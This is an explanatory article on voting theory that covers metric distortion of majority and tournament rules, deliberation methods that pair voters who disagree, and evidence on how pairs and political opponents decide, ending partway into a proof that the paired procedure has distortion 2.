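# Pairing voters who disagree and combining what they decide with a vote

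## What votes leave out, and what a conversation could add

Most voting methods collect a ballot from each voter separately and then count the ballots. A few newer methods also pair voters who disagree about two options, let each pair talk, and count the option the pair jointly supports alongside the ordinary votes. These methods come from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. They respond to an old complaint that voters can use ballots to report what they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

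*The Power of Two* (Ye, 2026) illustrates the complaint with a hiring committee of 99 members choosing between candidates X and Y. Fifty members slightly prefer X. The other 49 strongly prefer Y, perhaps because Y fits the direction they want for the department and they expect X to do it serious harm. A majority vote elects X by 50 to 49, even though X's supporters would barely have minded losing.

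### Asking people how much they care

A ranking shows the order in which a voter prefers the options, but not how strongly they prefer one to another. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, give the example of a group choosing dinner. Alice mildly prefers pizza to steak and steak to burger. Bob, a vegetarian, might submit the same ranking even though pizza is the only option he can eat. A voting rule that uses only rankings has to treat Alice and Bob the same way.

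The natural remedy is to ask voters to put a number on how much they value each option. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues point out in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* that people find it much easier to compare options, and may not know their own values at all. Ye thinks it unrealistic to ask the public whether they prefer X at least √2 times as much as Y, which seems right.

People who do supply numbers use them differently. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions that everyone should have answered the same way. The answers differed substantially, and the differences in how people used the scale correlated with demographics. So one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's. The problem is worse with open-ended scales, such as dollar amounts. In an experiment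 on punitive damages, reported in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) found that people eligible for jury service largely agreed on how outrageous a defendant's conduct was and how severely to punish it, but their dollar awards varied erratically.

In an election, grades also help decide the outcome, which gives voters a reason to misstate them. During the first round of the 2012 French presidential election, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2018), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, invited voters to grade the candidates on one of several scales, the shortest running from 0 to 1 and the longest from 0 to 20. Grades on the longer scales were not simply proportional to those on the shorter ones, so the choice of scale could change who won. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different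 versions of evaluative voting*, ran a similar experiment in 2017 and found that longer scales gave otherwise equal voters unequal weight, depending on how inclined they were to vote strategically. *Overstating*, a theoretical paper by Nuñez and Laslier (2010), shows that strategic voters in large elections with several options exaggerate so much that a finer scale does not change the possible outcomes. This result does not carry over to electorates with few voters, so grades might work for a committee even if they would not work for a city.

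### Preferences as distances

Measuring how much information a ballot loses requires a model of the preferences behind it. The usual model places voters and options as points in a common space, where the distance $d(v, X)$ represents how bad it is for voter $v$ if X wins. The reasoning is the same whether the space is a line from left to right or has dozens of dimensions. Voters rank nearer options above farther ones, and whoever runs the vote sees the rankings but not the distances. *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015) founded this line of work and showed that every possible collection of rankings fits some set of distances, so the model does not exclude any election in advance.

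The one substantial assumption is the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third. Suppose a committee member is at distance 1 from X and 1.01 from Y. Then X and Y are at most 2.01 apart, because the route between them through that member has length 2.01. A colleague located exactly at Y therefore loses at most 2.01 if X wins. Without the triangle inequality, that colleague could lose a million, and no rule that uses only ballots could limit the loss.

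The *social cost* of an option is the sum of all voters' distances to it, and lower is better. Ye gives no distances for the committee, but as an example, X could be at 0 and Y at 1 on a line, with the 50 mild supporters of X at 0.45 and the 49 firm supporters of Y at 1. The social cost of X is then 50 × 0.45 + 49 × 1 = 71.5, which is 2.6 times the social cost of Y, 50 × 0.55 = 27.5.

If the 50 are at 0 and the 49 at 0.55 instead, every ballot stays the same and X still wins by 50 to 49, but X now has a social cost of 26.95 and Y has one of 72.05. Nobody looking only at the ballots could distinguish the two committees. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved more generally that, given only the rankings, any option might be the best one unless every voter prefers the same rival to it.

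Since no rule can always find the best option, the question becomes how far off it can be. The *distortion* of a rule is the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{social cost of the winner}}{\text{social cost of the best option}}$$

over all elections and all distances that fit what the rule was told. A distortion of 1 would mean a rule that never errs.

With two options and no conversation between voters, the lowest distortion a *deterministic* rule can guarantee is 3. A deterministic rule always returns the same winner for the same ballots. Suppose half the voters prefer X, half prefer Y, and the rule picks X. Suppose also that X is at 0 and Y is at 1 on a line, with X's supporters just to the left of 1/2 and Y's supporters at 1. The average distance from voters to X is then about ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and the average distance to Y is about ½ × ½ = 0.25. The ratio approaches 3 as X's supporters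 approach the midpoint. If the rule picks Y instead, the mirror-image arrangement gives the same ratio.

Majority rule never does worse than this. Suppose X wins with a share $p$ of the $n$ voters, and let $D$ be the distance between X and Y.

- Each voter who prefers X is at least $D/2$ from Y. (If a voter were closer than that to Y, the triangle inequality would put X more than $D/2$ away, and the voter would prefer Y.) So the social cost of Y is at least $pnD/2$.
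- Choosing X instead of Y adds cost only for the $(1-p)n$ voters who prefer Y, and at most $D$ for each.

The ratio is therefore at most

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)nD}{pnD/2} = \frac{2}{p} - 1.$$

The ceiling is 3 for an even split, 2 for a two-thirds majority, and 1 for unanimity. In Ye's committee, $p$ = 50/99 for X, which gives a ceiling of 2.96. Y has 49 supporters, so its ceiling is 3.04. X is therefore very slightly safer on the ballots alone. The majority vote makes good use of the ballots, but they contain too little information.

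### What a worst-case ratio is good for

The guarantee appeals to designers because it holds without anyone having to find out where the voters stand or what dimensions they disagree on. In *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) argue that a rule with a guarantee across all such spaces of voter positions is unlikely to behave unreasonably. They put less weight on whether any particular space describes real voters.

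The ceiling describes the worst case and doesn't predict how a particular election will turn out. If the 50 stood exactly at X and the 49 exactly at Y, the voters' total distance would be 49 from X and 50 from Y. The majority vote would have made no mistake, but the ceiling would still be 2.96. A rule with a lower ceiling than another can still do worse in most real elections, so a designer choosing between the two also needs evidence about ordinary electorates.

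A low total can also include a ruinous loss to one voter, if many others each save a little. Cai and colleagues cite a somewhat reassuring result that if a rule has distortion $D$ for average cost, its distortion is at most $D + 2$ for a broad class of other measures, including the cost to the worst-off voter. Adding up costs also assumes that a unit of loss to one person equals a unit of loss to another, which Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl concede does not suit every decision. They also assume that voters report their true rankings.

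### Three options and more

With two options there is little left to design, since majority rule already attains the best possible guarantee. With three, majorities can contradict each other. A *head-to-head contest* compares two options by counting how many voters rank each above the other. Take three voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
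| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever option wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same other option. The Marquis de Condorcet described such majority cycles in 1785.

A *tournament rule* picks a winner using only the strength of each option in each head-to-head contest, not the full rankings. The oldest example is the Copeland rule, which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. In the cycle above, every option wins one, so the rule needs a tie-break. Ramon Llull proposed the rule in the 13th century, according to *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (Charikar, Tan and colleagues, 2025).

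Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved that the Copeland rule has distortion 5. The distortion exceeds 3 because the winner may lose directly to the best option. Suppose W has the most wins but the best option, X, beats W. Then, leaving ties aside, W must beat some option Z that beats X. Otherwise X would beat W and everything W beats, and so have more wins than W. Each of the two victories limits the loss to a factor of 3. Multiplying the factors gives a bound of 9, which a more careful count lowers to 5.

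Tournament rules are attractive mainly because they need little information from voters. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways but form only 45 head-to-head contests. An organiser can estimate the result of each contest by asking a random sample of voters which of the two options they prefer, so nobody has to rank all ten.

Contest results leave out some of the information in voters' rankings. For example, suppose one election has two voters who rank A, B, C and C, B, A, and another has two voters who rank B, A, C and C, A, B. Both voters put B in the middle in the first election and A in the middle in the second. But every contest in both elections ends in a 1–1 tie, so a tournament rule must name the same winner in both.

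This loss raises distortion. The lowest distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee from full rankings is 3. Charikar and colleagues proved that every deterministic tournament rule has distortion at least 3.1128 when there are five or more options, and they designed one with distortion at most 3.9312. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) narrows the range for the best such rule to between 3.1828 and 3.8284 ($1 + 2\sqrt{2}$), though its lower bound needs at least 17 options. A designer with a short list of options gives up less than these general bounds suggest. The same paper gives a tournament rule that stays below 3.34 for five or six options, and a distortion of 3 was already known to be attainable for four or fewer.

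The lower bounds in both papers use the same idea as the two committees above. The proof fixes one set of contest results. For each option a rule might elect, it then constructs a different electorate that produces exactly those results and for which that option is a bad choice. A rule that uses only the contest results has to elect the same option for all of these electorates, so it chooses badly for at least one of them.

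Rules that choose the winner by lottery can do better. Cai and colleagues prove that one such rule has distortion at most 2.1248, but their result does not change the range for deterministic tournament rules.

### What talking might add

*Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) shows how much it helps to know how strongly voters feel when there are two options. It measures the strength of a preference as the voter's distance to the option they like less divided by their distance to the one they prefer. If the voting rule can also use whether each voter's ratio exceeds $1 + \sqrt{2}$, about 2.41, the best achievable distortion falls from 3 to 1.83. In the first version of the committee above, the members at 0.45 have a ratio of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, so their preferences count as mild. The members at 1 are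 exactly at Y, so their preferences count as strong.

Exact ratios for every voter would bring the distortion down only to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The remaining loss arises because ratios are relative. A voter at distances 1 and 2 and a voter at distances 10 and 20 both like one option twice as much as the other, but the second has ten times as much at stake. Most of the possible gain comes from the crude yes-or-no fact, which is encouraging if it has to be obtained indirectly. Abramowitz and colleagues mention discussion as one way to do this, since a meeting may decide in favour of a minority once discussion has revealed that its members care far more than an apathetic majority.

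A conversation between two voters who disagree could work the same way. Suppose that after talking, a pair supports the option with the smaller total distance to its two members (the *averaging model*). In the first version of the committee, a member at 0.45 talks with a member at 1. Their total distance is 1.45 to X and 0.55 to Y, so the pair supports Y. In the second version, the members are at 0 and 0.55. Their total distance is 0.55 to X and 1.45 to Y, so the pair supports X. The ballots were 50 to 49 in both versions, but forty-nine such pairs would all support Y in the first and X in the second, without any member having to report a number.

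Munagala, Ye and Zhang (2026) build a voting method on this assumption in *Deliberation via Matching* and use it to bring a tournament rule back to distortion 3. In their model, talking reveals how strongly people care but doesn't change their views. Ye explicitly calls it a model of aggregation and "not a model of persuasion or opinion change". Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) made a similar assumption in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, where small groups report a joint preference that follows from fixed distances.

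Real conversations also change minds, which is much of the reason for holding deliberative polls, which survey people before and after organised discussion. Persuasion may well be good, but it does not fit the mathematics above, where views stay fixed and talking helps to find the one option that is best throughout. If views change, the distances change too, and somebody has to decide whether the winner should suit the voters' views from before the discussion or after it, a choice that a distortion bound does not help with.

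Munagala and colleagues show that in a large electorate their method needs only a small random sample of voters, so the population's preferences would stay practically the same even if everyone in the sample changed their mind. The pairs' choices can still misrepresent those preferences, because a voter whose partner has persuaded them no longer contributes their original distance to the pair's choice. Suppose a mild supporter of X comes out of a conversation supporting Y. They may have seen how much X would hurt their partner, in which case the pair's choice carries the information that the ballots lacked. They may instead have learned a fact about Y that would have moved most of the other 49 mild supporters as well, or have given way to a senior colleague. The organiser records one pair for Y in each case, but the theorems apply only if the pair would have made the same choice by adding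 up its members' original distances.

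## Deciding what to ask of a pair, and what real pairs do

An organiser who wants two voters to talk can ask them to choose the better of two options that the organiser names, pick a favourite from the whole list, or rank the list. The pair could also invent a compromise that is not on the list, but that calls for a different kind of method. Asking for a favourite can make the conversation worthless, even though it probably sounds the most natural.

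### Why favourites fail

In an example from Goel, Goyal and Munagala's *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, one option lies at distance $1+\delta$ from every voter, where $\delta$ is a tiny positive number. Every possible group of $k$ voters also has its own favourite option, at distance 1 from its members and distance 3 from everyone else.

With pairs, $k$ is 2. Suppose a village of 100 people has to choose one project. Each pair of villagers can think of a scheme that suits only the two of them, which makes 4,950 schemes. There is also a park, at distance 1.01 from everybody. If the organiser asks for favourites, each pair names its own scheme. The two have nothing to discuss, because both already preferred that scheme to the park.

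Nobody names the park, so a rule that elects one of the named favourites must elect some pair's scheme. That scheme's social cost is 2 × 1 + 98 × 3 = 296, against 101 for the park. The ratio is 2.93, and it approaches 3 as the village grows and $\delta$ shrinks. A deterministic rule can already guarantee a ratio of at most 3 from ordinary rankings, without anyone talking. Groups of four or five do no better in a large enough village.

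The park does much better when the organiser names two options, because 98 of the 100 villagers prefer it to any given scheme. If one of the 98 talks with one of the scheme's two supporters, their distances total 2.02 for the park and 4 for the scheme, so under the averaging model the pair supports the park. Asking for favourites doesn't reveal this support, because every villager ranks the park 100th out of 4,951 options, behind 99 private schemes and ahead of 4,851 others.

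The construction needs a separate scheme for every pair, so it does not describe a town with six options on its list. A milder version of the problem could still occur there if many pairs have different first choices but the same close second choice.

Asking pairs to rank the whole list avoids the problem if the voting rule uses the lower places, but some good rules don't. Plurality veto, which has distortion 3 on ordinary ballots, always elects some voter's favourite, so it would again elect a private scheme if the organiser applied it to the pairs' rankings.

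Under the averaging model, a pair ranks options by their total distance from its two members, so one ranking of ten options gives the same results for all 45 head-to-head contests as 45 separate conversations would. But to produce that ranking, two people must keep track of ten totals in one sitting. They may also agree about most of the contests, and in those the joint ranking only repeats their ballots. Munagala and colleagues instead take one contest at a time and pair voters who disagree about it, which seems more realistic for people with 15 minutes to talk.

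### Two models of the answer

Any prediction of what a pair will choose needs a measure of how strongly each member feels. Goel and colleagues take the difference between a voter's distances to the two options and divide it by the distance between the options. Leaving aside its direction, the strength of voter $v$'s preference is

$$\frac{|d(v,X)-d(v,Y)|}{d(X,Y)}.$$

An indifferent voter has strength 0, and the triangle inequality caps the strength at 1. This measure reflects how much a voter has at stake, unlike the ratio of distances that Abramowitz and colleagues used.

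In one example, X is at 0 and Y is at 1 on a line, with Carol at 0.4 and Dan at 0.9. Carol is 0.4 from X and 0.6 from Y, so she prefers X with strength 0.2. Dan is 0.9 from X and 0.1 from Y, so he prefers Y with strength 0.8.

Under the averaging model, the pair's total distance is 1.3 to X (0.4 + 0.9) and 0.7 to Y (0.6 + 0.1), so they always support Y.

In the *random choice model*, each option's chance of winning the pair's support is proportional to the total strength on its side. Y's chance is 0.8/(0.2 + 0.8), or 80%. The idea is that people who care more usually steer the discussion their way, but sometimes fail.

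The random choice model can also describe people changing their minds. Suppose Carol switches to Y with probability 0.8 and Dan switches to X with probability 0.2, and somebody then picks one of the two at random and records that person's opinion. The chance of recording Y is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.8, which is 80% again. An organiser who saw only pair outcomes could not tell whether Carol had changed her mind or given way.

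Goel and colleagues also consider conversations in which strength matters less. In one variant, the chances are proportional to a function that rises more slowly than strength, such as its square root. Dan's strength is four times Carol's, but its square root is only twice as large, so Y's chance falls to two in three. Another variant scales down each person's chance of switching. If Carol switches with probability 0.4 and Dan with probability 0.1, Y's chance is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.9, or 65%.

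| How Carol and Dan decide | Chance that they support Y |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 100% |
| Random choice | 80% |
| Random choice, square roots of strengths | 67% |
| Random choice, half as much switching | 65% |
| No switching, one member's opinion at random | 50% |

Pairs look very competent under the averaging model, but a pair's answer doesn't show the margin between its members' strengths. If Dan moves to 0.61, his strength is 0.22 against Carol's 0.2. Under averaging, a hundred such pairs would still all support Y. Under random choice, about 52 would, so the count would show that the two sides care almost equally. This probably helps explain why the distortion proved for pairs is lower under random choice than under averaging.

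Neither model includes party loyalty, deference by people who know little about the subject, or differences in how persuasive people are. Goel and colleagues list all three as open problems.

### What averaging takes for granted

One of the averaging model's two assumptions about people is that a pair correctly weighs the strength of its members' preferences. Two voters who disagree only need to recognise which of them has more at stake, not how much more, because adding up their distances always favours the option that member prefers. Carol and Dan can therefore choose the option Dan prefers once they recognise that he has more at stake.

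A pair also does itself little harm by getting a close case wrong, although the organiser still counts its answer as much as any other. With Dan at 0.61, wrongly supporting X puts the two of them at a total distance of 1.01 from their choice instead of 0.99. With Dan at 0.9, the total is 1.3 instead of 0.7, so errors in lopsided cases like this one are a bigger problem for the model.

The other assumption is that the members' views stay fixed. Carol still prefers X after the conversation, but she supports Y as one half of a pair, much as someone who prefers steak might agree to a vegetarian restaurant.

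### Can two people tell who feels more strongly?

The closest laboratory work concerns pairs who disagree about something they saw. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, showed pairs of people two displays of six striped patches, each display for 85 milliseconds. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately decided which display contained that patch, and if they disagreed, they talked until they agreed on an answer.

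The model that best fitted the results assumes that each person conveys a level of confidence, which is the strength of what they saw divided by the noise in their own perception. The pair adds the two confidences, counting one display as positive and the other as negative, and follows the sign of the sum. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the members' sensitivities, meaning how sharply each can distinguish the displays. Dividing by the noise leaves both confidences equally noisy, so adding them multiplies the noise by $\sqrt{2}$ while the signals add in full. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

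$$s_{\text{pair}} = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Two equally good observers should do about 41% better together than either would alone. If one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.2, the pair has a sensitivity of 0.85, which is worse than the better observer alone. Pairing helps only when the weaker member's sensitivity is more than about 41% of the stronger member's.

In the first experiment, 15 pairs with fairly similar members clearly outperformed their better member, by about as much as the model predicted. In another experiment, the researchers secretly degraded the images of one or both members in 11 pairs. When the images were unequal, the pairs did not reliably outperform their better member, and most of the results below the 40% mark were worse than that member's own.

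Two further experiments each removed one part of the procedure. Fourteen pairs who could see each other's answers but not talk did no better than their better member. Eleven pairs who could talk but never learned which answers were correct still gained from talking. This is encouraging for voting, because nobody tells voters the right answer afterwards.

The fitted model has the same form as the averaging model. Each person contributes a quantity with a direction and a strength, and the pair adds the two and decides by the sign of the sum. So people can apparently tell each other how strongly they lean towards an answer and combine that information sensibly, at least when they are judging stripes.

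The 40% limit probably does not apply here. In the visual task, both observers want to get the same fact right, and the weaker observer's opinion is a poor guide to it, so adding that opinion at full confidence makes the pair's decision worse. Dan's 0.8 is what he stands to lose, not a noisy estimate of something Carol is also trying to estimate, and the averaging model requires adding it to what she stands to lose.

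Another finding is harder to interpret. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision making across cultures*, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2015) found that people doing a visual task in Denmark, Iran and China gave a partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, however much the two differed in competence. Neither telling them about the gap nor paying them for joint accuracy eliminated this bias.

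Equal weighting of preferences could mean two things. Carol might count a unit of loss to Dan as heavily as a unit of loss to herself, which is the averaging model. Or she might think that each of them has one opinion and the two cancel out. Their answer would then be close to a coin toss, and they would sometimes choose wrongly even when one of them has much more at stake than the other. Plenty of people would defend this second attitude on principle, since elections work that way. We can't tell from the experiments on competence which attitude people would bring to a conversation about a bypass.

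There are reasons to worry about the second. The review *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people weight opinions equally to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a hard decision, and neighbours arguing about a road could have both motives. It also notes that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence. If Carol exaggerates her mild preference to match Dan's, or Dan politely understates his, their decision won't reflect the difference that the organiser hoped to learn about.

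*How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence even when it pointed to the wrong answer, and in those cases did worse than one person alone. In a conversation about preferences, the corresponding mistake would be to assume that a fluent, assured speaker has a great deal at stake.

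The two may not need to talk at all. *Does interaction matter?* cites a finding that adopting the more confident person's answer can do better than either member alone, with no interaction between them. For two voters who disagree, the averaging model amounts to the same rule, with strength of preference in place of confidence. The organiser could ask Carol and Dan for a number each and follow the larger, but that would bring back the problems with grades. It is plausible that a conversation would help, because Dan has to explain the reasons for his number to someone who can ask questions, but none of these experiments tests this.

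The laboratory experiments could not have tested this, because both members of a pair wanted to find the right display and so had good reason to report their confidence honestly. Carol and Dan want different winners, which gives each a motive to exaggerate. The experimenters also knew the correct answer to every trial, whereas nobody can check Dan's 0.8. A direct test would have to create conflicting stakes. For instance, experimenters could pay Carol €2 if the pair chooses X and Dan €8 if it chooses Y, forbid side payments, and count how often such pairs choose Y.

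### Do opponents change each other's minds?

Studies of conversations between political opponents give a better idea of whether views stay fixed, because researchers usually survey participants' policy views afterwards. They also measure how participants feel about the other side, which is separate. Carol could come to like people who support Y without moving closer to Y herself.

Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired American Democrats and Republicans who were strangers to each other and had them talk by video for about 12 minutes. In the first study, everybody discussed what a perfect day would look like, and the researchers told a randomly chosen part of the sample that their partner supported the other party. The study therefore compares people who knew this about their partner with people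 who did not, and both groups had a conversation. A second study added one group assigned to discuss what they liked about their own party and another assigned to discuss what they disliked about the other party.

Deutschland spricht ("Germany Talks"), a German newspaper initiative, matches strangers for private meetings about divisive political issues. *How In-Person Conversations Shape Political Polarization* (Fang, Heuser and Stötzer, 2023) studied the 2018 round, in which people met face to face. Nobody randomised who met, so the study used a comparison meant to approximate random assignment. Both people had to accept a match after the organisers proposed it. Among those who accepted first, the study compared people whose partner then also accepted with people whose partner did not, adjusting for what the partner had been able to read about them. Participants answered surveys five days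 before the official meeting date and a week after it.

The most recent of these studies replaced one of the two people with a chatbot. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had US adults choose a political issue and discuss it with GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. They randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other party, and to agree or disagree with the participant's position.

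| Study | Sample | Feelings about the other side | Own policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santoro and Broockman, first study: perfect day | 478 | Warmth up 0.34 standard deviations (9 degrees on a "feeling thermometer"); gone after three months | No detectable change |
| Santoro and Broockman, second study: perfect day or the parties | 338 in four groups | Warmth up 0.41 standard deviations after perfect-day talk; no significant change after talk about the parties | No change that survived correction for multiple tests |
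| Fang and colleagues: contrary-minded partner | 748 | Negative beliefs and attitudes down 0.27 standard deviations | No convergence |
| Fang and colleagues: like-minded partner | 775 | Little sign of change | 0.15 standard deviations more extreme |
| Kim and colleagues: chatbot | 1,983 | Gap in warmth between own and other party down 3.0 to 5.3 points, compared with a chatbot that agreed and shared the participant's party; gone after a month | No detectable change |

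The results in the last column seem to support the assumption that views stay fixed. In two countries, a single conversation with an opponent, whether in person, on video or in text, barely changed average policy views. Fang and colleagues add that Blattner and Koenen found the same pattern in the online 2021 round of the German programme. The German participants were more likely to discuss a topic if they disagreed about it, and those with more disagreements had longer meetings, so they were not avoiding the subject.

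Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, though. People who talk about their perfect day have little reason to change their minds about taxes, and only 24% of those who knew their partner's party in the first American study said they had talked about politics. The groups in the second study who discussed the parties are more relevant. Those who talked about the other party's flaws moved 0.17 standard deviations toward that party's policy views, with a *p*-value of 0.03 before correction for multiple tests and 0.17 after. The groups averaged about 85 people each, so the study could easily have missed a modest amount of persuasion.

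The chatbot experiment is much larger, but a chatbot has nothing at stake and cannot be one of the voters in a pair. The chatbot was also instructed to stay civil, and it ran on GPT-4.1, which is well behind current models. The experiment is good evidence that a few polite exchanges don't change people's positions on an issue they care about. It provides little evidence of what a stronger model would achieve if instructed to persuade.

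An average can also stay the same while individuals change their views. If as many people harden their views as soften them, a survey may find no effect, but the averaging model would be wrong about most of the pairs.

The assumption that views stay fixed is safest for old, familiar disputes. Most participants in these studies had probably held their opinions on immigration or on the two parties for years. Voters comparing two designs for a library may have thought about them for only five minutes, and one good argument could change their views a lot. Where people are still learning about the options, the organiser should expect some persuasion, as the organisers of deliberative polls do.

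Old disputes create a different difficulty. None of these studies asked the two people to agree on anything. Carol's view of a bypass can stay the same after an hour with Dan and still fit the model, but the model also requires her to put her name to Dan's option. The field studies show that opponents can talk without converting each other. Neither they nor the visual experiments measured whether opponents can then settle on one option for the right reason.

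Warmer feelings might make it easier for Carol to give way, but results conflict on whether talking about politics produces them. It had no significant effect on warmth in the American video calls, but was associated with less hostility in the German meetings. The Germans had volunteered to talk with a stranger, had accepted a particular partner based on an introduction, and met in person, and any of these could account for the difference. Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to the experience of meeting the other person, and report that a bad experience could cancel or even reverse it. Their 2025 journal version reaches the same conclusion.

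The two experiments that followed people for longer found that the warmth fades within one to three months. This matters a lot to anyone trying to reduce polarisation, but much less to an organiser who records the pair's answer when the conversation ends.

The German result is a small argument for pairing voters who disagree, because only the conversations between people who already agreed made views more extreme. Pairing by disagreement doesn't fully prevent this, since two people who disagree about X and Y can share almost all their other politics and may spend the time confirming each other's opinions on everything else.

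### What to ask and what to write down

A facilitator should name two options and ask about the two people together, for example, "Thinking of both of you, and of how much this matters to each, which of these two would you rather see win?" Asking "Which option is better?" invites a debate that one side wins, so the pair's answer will depend more on persuasion. If the facilitator doesn't mention how much the choice matters to each person, people who count each person's opinion equally have no reason to do anything but toss a coin.

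It also seems wise to start with what each option would mean for each person, and leave the merits of their own side until later. In the second American study, people asked to say what they liked about their own party felt considerably less listened to than the comparison group, by 0.67 standard deviations. Those who discussed the other party's flaws showed no such drop. One result about political parties is weak evidence for a rule about facilitation, but following the rule takes no extra effort.

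The pair outcome alone is too little to record. Most of the doubts above concern the reason for an answer, and a facilitator can learn something about the reason with a few extra questions:

1. Before the two meet, ask each of them privately which option they prefer. The organiser needs this anyway, both to count the individual votes and to find voters who disagree.
2. At the same point, ask each how much the choice matters to them, on a short scale and in a sentence of their own. Keep this out of the count.
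3. After the conversation, write down which option the pair supports, or that they could not agree.
4. Separate them, and ask each again which option they personally prefer and why the pair answered as it did.

The ratings in the second step should stay private during the conversation. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012) tested a five-step confidence scale in the same kind of visual task, with about 15 pairs in each condition. When one member had much worse images, pairs who talked did worse than their better member, while pairs who only showed each other their ratings did not. When both members had equally good images, pairs who only talked did best, and significantly better than pairs who also showed each other their ratings. The researchers suggest that rating one's own confidence takes up attention the conversation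 needs. Their participants made the same split-second judgement over and over, so the effect may not appear in one long discussion, but the facilitator loses nothing by collecting the ratings beforehand.

The form needs a separate line for "could not agree". In the theory, every pair supports one of the two options, and an exact tie can go either way. A real pair may be deadlocked even though one member has far more at stake. If the facilitator keeps pressing until somebody yields, the form will record the choice of the more patient member. The organiser should decide how to count deadlocks before the first conversation, when nobody yet knows which option the decision would help.

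The private question in the fourth step helps the organiser find out whether Carol supported Y because the choice matters more to Dan, as the averaging model assumes, or for some other reason. If she now prefers Y herself because Dan told her that the site for X floods every winter, the organiser should share that information with every voter, including those who never took part in a conversation.

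## Scoring a contest between two options

After the conversations, the organiser knows which option each voter privately prefers and which option each pair supported. Munagala and colleagues combine the two by adding them up. For a contest between A and B, the procedure is:

1. Split the voters into those who prefer A and those who prefer B.
2. Form a *maximum matching*, which means as many separate pairs as possible, each joining one voter from either side. If 60 voters prefer A and 40 prefer B, there are 40 pairs, and 20 of A's supporters have no partner.
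3. Let each pair talk, and record the option it supports.
4. Give each option one point for every individual vote and $w$ points for every pair that supports it.

Every individual vote counts, whether or not the voter had a partner. The organiser chooses the *deliberation weight* $w$ in advance. With $w = 0$ the conversations have no effect and the procedure is an ordinary majority vote. With $w = 1$ a pair outcome counts as much as one ballot.

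Each pair joins two voters who disagree, since two who agree would only repeat their ballots. The pairs can form any maximum matching. The choice of matching can change the count, and sometimes the winner, but the guarantee proved below holds for every maximum matching.

To write this as a formula, let $n$ be the number of voters, $|AB|$ the number who prefer A to B, and $W_A$ the number of pairs that support A. The score of A against B is

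$$\text{score}(AB) = \frac{|AB| + w\,W_A}{n},$$

and the score of B against A has the same form, with $|BA|$ and $W_B$. The two scores add up to more than 1, and the total depends on how evenly the voters split. At $w = 1$, a contest in which 100 voters split 50–50 has 150 points to share out, while one in which they split 90–10 has only 110. Dividing by the total gives each option's share of the points:

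$$f(AB) = \frac{\text{score}(AB)}{\text{score}(AB)+\text{score}(BA)}.$$

With only two options, A wins if $f(AB)$ is above one half, that is, if A has more points than B. The normalised form is useful when there are several options and a rule has to compare the strength of different contests.

### Five voters

A is at 0 on a line and B is at 1. Three voters are at 0.4, Carol's earlier position, and two are at 0.9, Dan's earlier position. The social cost of A is 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.0, and the social cost of B is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.0. A majority vote elects A by 3 to 2, even though A's social cost is 1.5 times B's.

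A maximum matching makes two pairs, each with one voter at 0.4 and one at 0.9, and leaves one of the Carols unpaired. Both pairs support B, as Carol and Dan did under the averaging model. At $w = 1$, B's two votes and two pair wins give it 4 points to A's 3. Its share of the points, $f(BA)$, is 4/7, or about 57%.

For other weights, B has $2 + 2w$ points against 3 for A, so B wins when $w$ is more than 0.5. At 0.5 the options tie, and below that A wins on its three mild votes, despite what the two pairs reported.

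In Ye's committee of 99, the conversations need much less weight to change the result. In the first version, where X's supporters barely care, all 49 pairs support Y, so Y wins at any weight above 1/49. At $w = 1$, it wins by 98 points to 50. In the second version, all the pairs support X, which wins by 99 to 49 at the same weight.

A side with $m$ supporters takes part in at most $m$ pairs, so at $w = 1$ it can get at most $2m$ points. The other side gets at least $n - m$ points from individual votes, so a minority of less than a third always loses.

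The limit on a small group's influence sometimes makes the better option lose. Suppose 30 of 100 voters are at B and the other 70 are just on A's side of the midpoint. All 30 pairs support B, but A still wins 70 to 60, although A's social cost is about 65 and B's is about 35. An organiser who wants to avoid such mistakes would have to give up the limit, which also stops a small group from getting its way by persuading its partners that the matter is desperately important to its members.

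### Why the loss is at most a factor of 2

Munagala and colleagues prove that this procedure, with two options and $w = 1$, has distortion 2. Majority rule has distortion 3. Like the earlier proof for majority rule, theirs divides the winner's largest possible cost by the rival's smallest possible cost. Let A be the winner and B the rival, and let $D$ be the distance between them.

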